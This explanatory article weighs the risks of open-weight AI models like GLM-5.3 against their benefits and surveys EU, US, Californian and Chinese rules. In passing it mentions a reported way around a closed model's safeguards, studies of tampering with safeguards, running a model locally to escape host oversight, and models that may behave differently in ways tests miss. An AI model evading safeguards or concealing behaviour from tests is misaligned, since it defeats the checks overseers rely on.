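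These checks work only where companies apply them. No company that hosted GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI's Firefox experiment blocked the work. Z.ai's licence requires a hosting company to pass a security review before it offers GLM-5.3 commercially, but only if its revenue exceeds $10 billion in twelve months. An attacker can choose a smaller company or run the model without one. KIberblick calculates that a compressed copy of GLM-5.3 would just fit on a desktop Mac costing a little over €10,000. It would probably run slowly, but no hosting company would see what the attacker was doing. Identity checks also give honest users less privacy, which is one of the main reasons people choose open models.

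### The case for limits

The best argument for limits is that a developer cannot undo an open release but can still publish later if it waits. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, concludes that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. Because a lack of evidence would be a reason to wait, this test is demanding, particularly in biology, where there is little public evidence on the newest open models.

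*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first large cyber, biological or chemical attack involving AI. It ends with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) interviews Stephen Casper, who defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the model involved in such an event to be either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

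That prediction covers every model except well-guarded closed ones, so it is quite likely to be right if such an attack happens. The attack would support limits on open models only if the attacker had used one and would have struggled to do the same with a closed model. The damage threshold is also fairly low for hacking. The Binance theft was about six times the threshold, although it was a robbery rather than terrorism.

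*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) argues that policy hasn't kept pace with the technology. In 2025, UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, began a project to map how armed groups and other malicious actors outside governments could get AI, and to assess whether existing arms-control arrangements could help (*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Those arrangements may not work well for AI. Inspectors can count missiles and track nuclear material, but a model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place.

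Two House chairmen raised a different concern in a November 2026 report. They compared Chinese open models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American telephone carriers kept buying after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later spent billions of dollars replacing it. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models could be another foreign technology with "performance that is good enough" for American businesses. It also finds that these models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

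*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) covers the report, which recommends tracking where organisations use Chinese models, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation, and keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But the chairmen also want more American open models, and the report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Their plan could make American companies less dependent on China, but it would do little to stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3, and if it succeeded, attackers would have more models to choose from.

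### The case against limits

With open weights, outside researchers can examine a model's workings, alter it, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version, which a closed service doesn't allow. O'Brien and colleagues needed the weights to study what happens when people tamper with a model. Restricting open models could therefore slow work on the safeguards that would make them less dangerous.

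*The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) attributes businesses' growing use of open models to lower costs, data privacy and greater control. For instance, a hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and a developer can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Open models also help defenders when closed ones refuse their requests, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack.

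Another objection is that limits on open models would leave a few companies and governments in control of a technology that everyone depends on. Astral Codex Ten describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. People who depend on a closed service can lose access to it. According to the Stimson Center, the White House applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both products because it couldn't easily comply. A government can't switch off a downloaded model in this way, which protects criminals as well as users abroad.

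Closed developers have a financial interest in restricting free competitors. Three days after GLM-5.3 was announced, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Anthropic used to object to open models mainly over intellectual property theft but now emphasises safety, according to The Next Web. The companies' financial interest doesn't make their warnings wrong, and independent tests have confirmed much of what Anthropic reported about GLM-5.3.

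Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. According to SmarterX, 25 companies including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia urged Washington in a July 2026 letter not to restrict open weights, and Anthropic opposed the letter. In the version published by Microsoft (2026), the companies compare open models with open-source software and argue that open models spread the benefits of AI and encourage competition. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on.

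The most practical objection is that no country can bind developers everywhere. In June, the Stimson Center predicted an open model with Mythos's abilities within a year. GLM-5.3's weights came out two months later. If American limits had removed American open models, attackers would still have had GLM-5.3, while researchers and businesses would have had fewer alternatives to Chinese models. But Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's attempt to reduce hacking ability show that Chinese developers respond to these concerns, so some coordination may be possible.

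### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has the most extensive requirements. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation requirements. That exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and it gave the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026.

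The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That presumption may miss some capable open models. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token. If its base model trained on 27 trillion tokens, as GLM-5 did, the usual formula gives

6 × 40 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴

This is about two-thirds of the threshold, but later training also counts and could push the total over it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. GLM-5.3 may not qualify for the open-source exemption in any case, because its licence restricts large hosting companies.

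American policy has favoured open models under two presidents. Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden administration saw no need to restrict them at that point, and The Jerusalem Post reported that the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan encouraged developers to release them. In June 2026, after Mythos, President Trump ordered a framework for testing frontier models before release. Screening under the order can last up to 30 days, but it is voluntary for companies.

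The government finished the framework in August and decided not to publish it. It apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told AI companies that month they were considering adding these models. Leaving them out is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published. Developers can still volunteer for testing, and British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights.

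Congress has been moving the way the House chairmen want. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. California went further on safety with a law that took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the largest models, open or closed, to publish information about the models' risks. But it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about fifteen times the estimate for GLM-5.3's base model.

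China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it as a service to the public. Stanford researcher Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, says the rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. President Xi Jinping has supported open weights while calling for "human control" over AI. Z.ai and Moonshot therefore seem to have taken their precautions against hacking largely by choice, and could drop them for their next models.

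Europe's rules bind Chinese developers only if they want to do business there. The Commission could fine a company or order its model off the European market, but people in Europe could still download the weights from a site hosted elsewhere.
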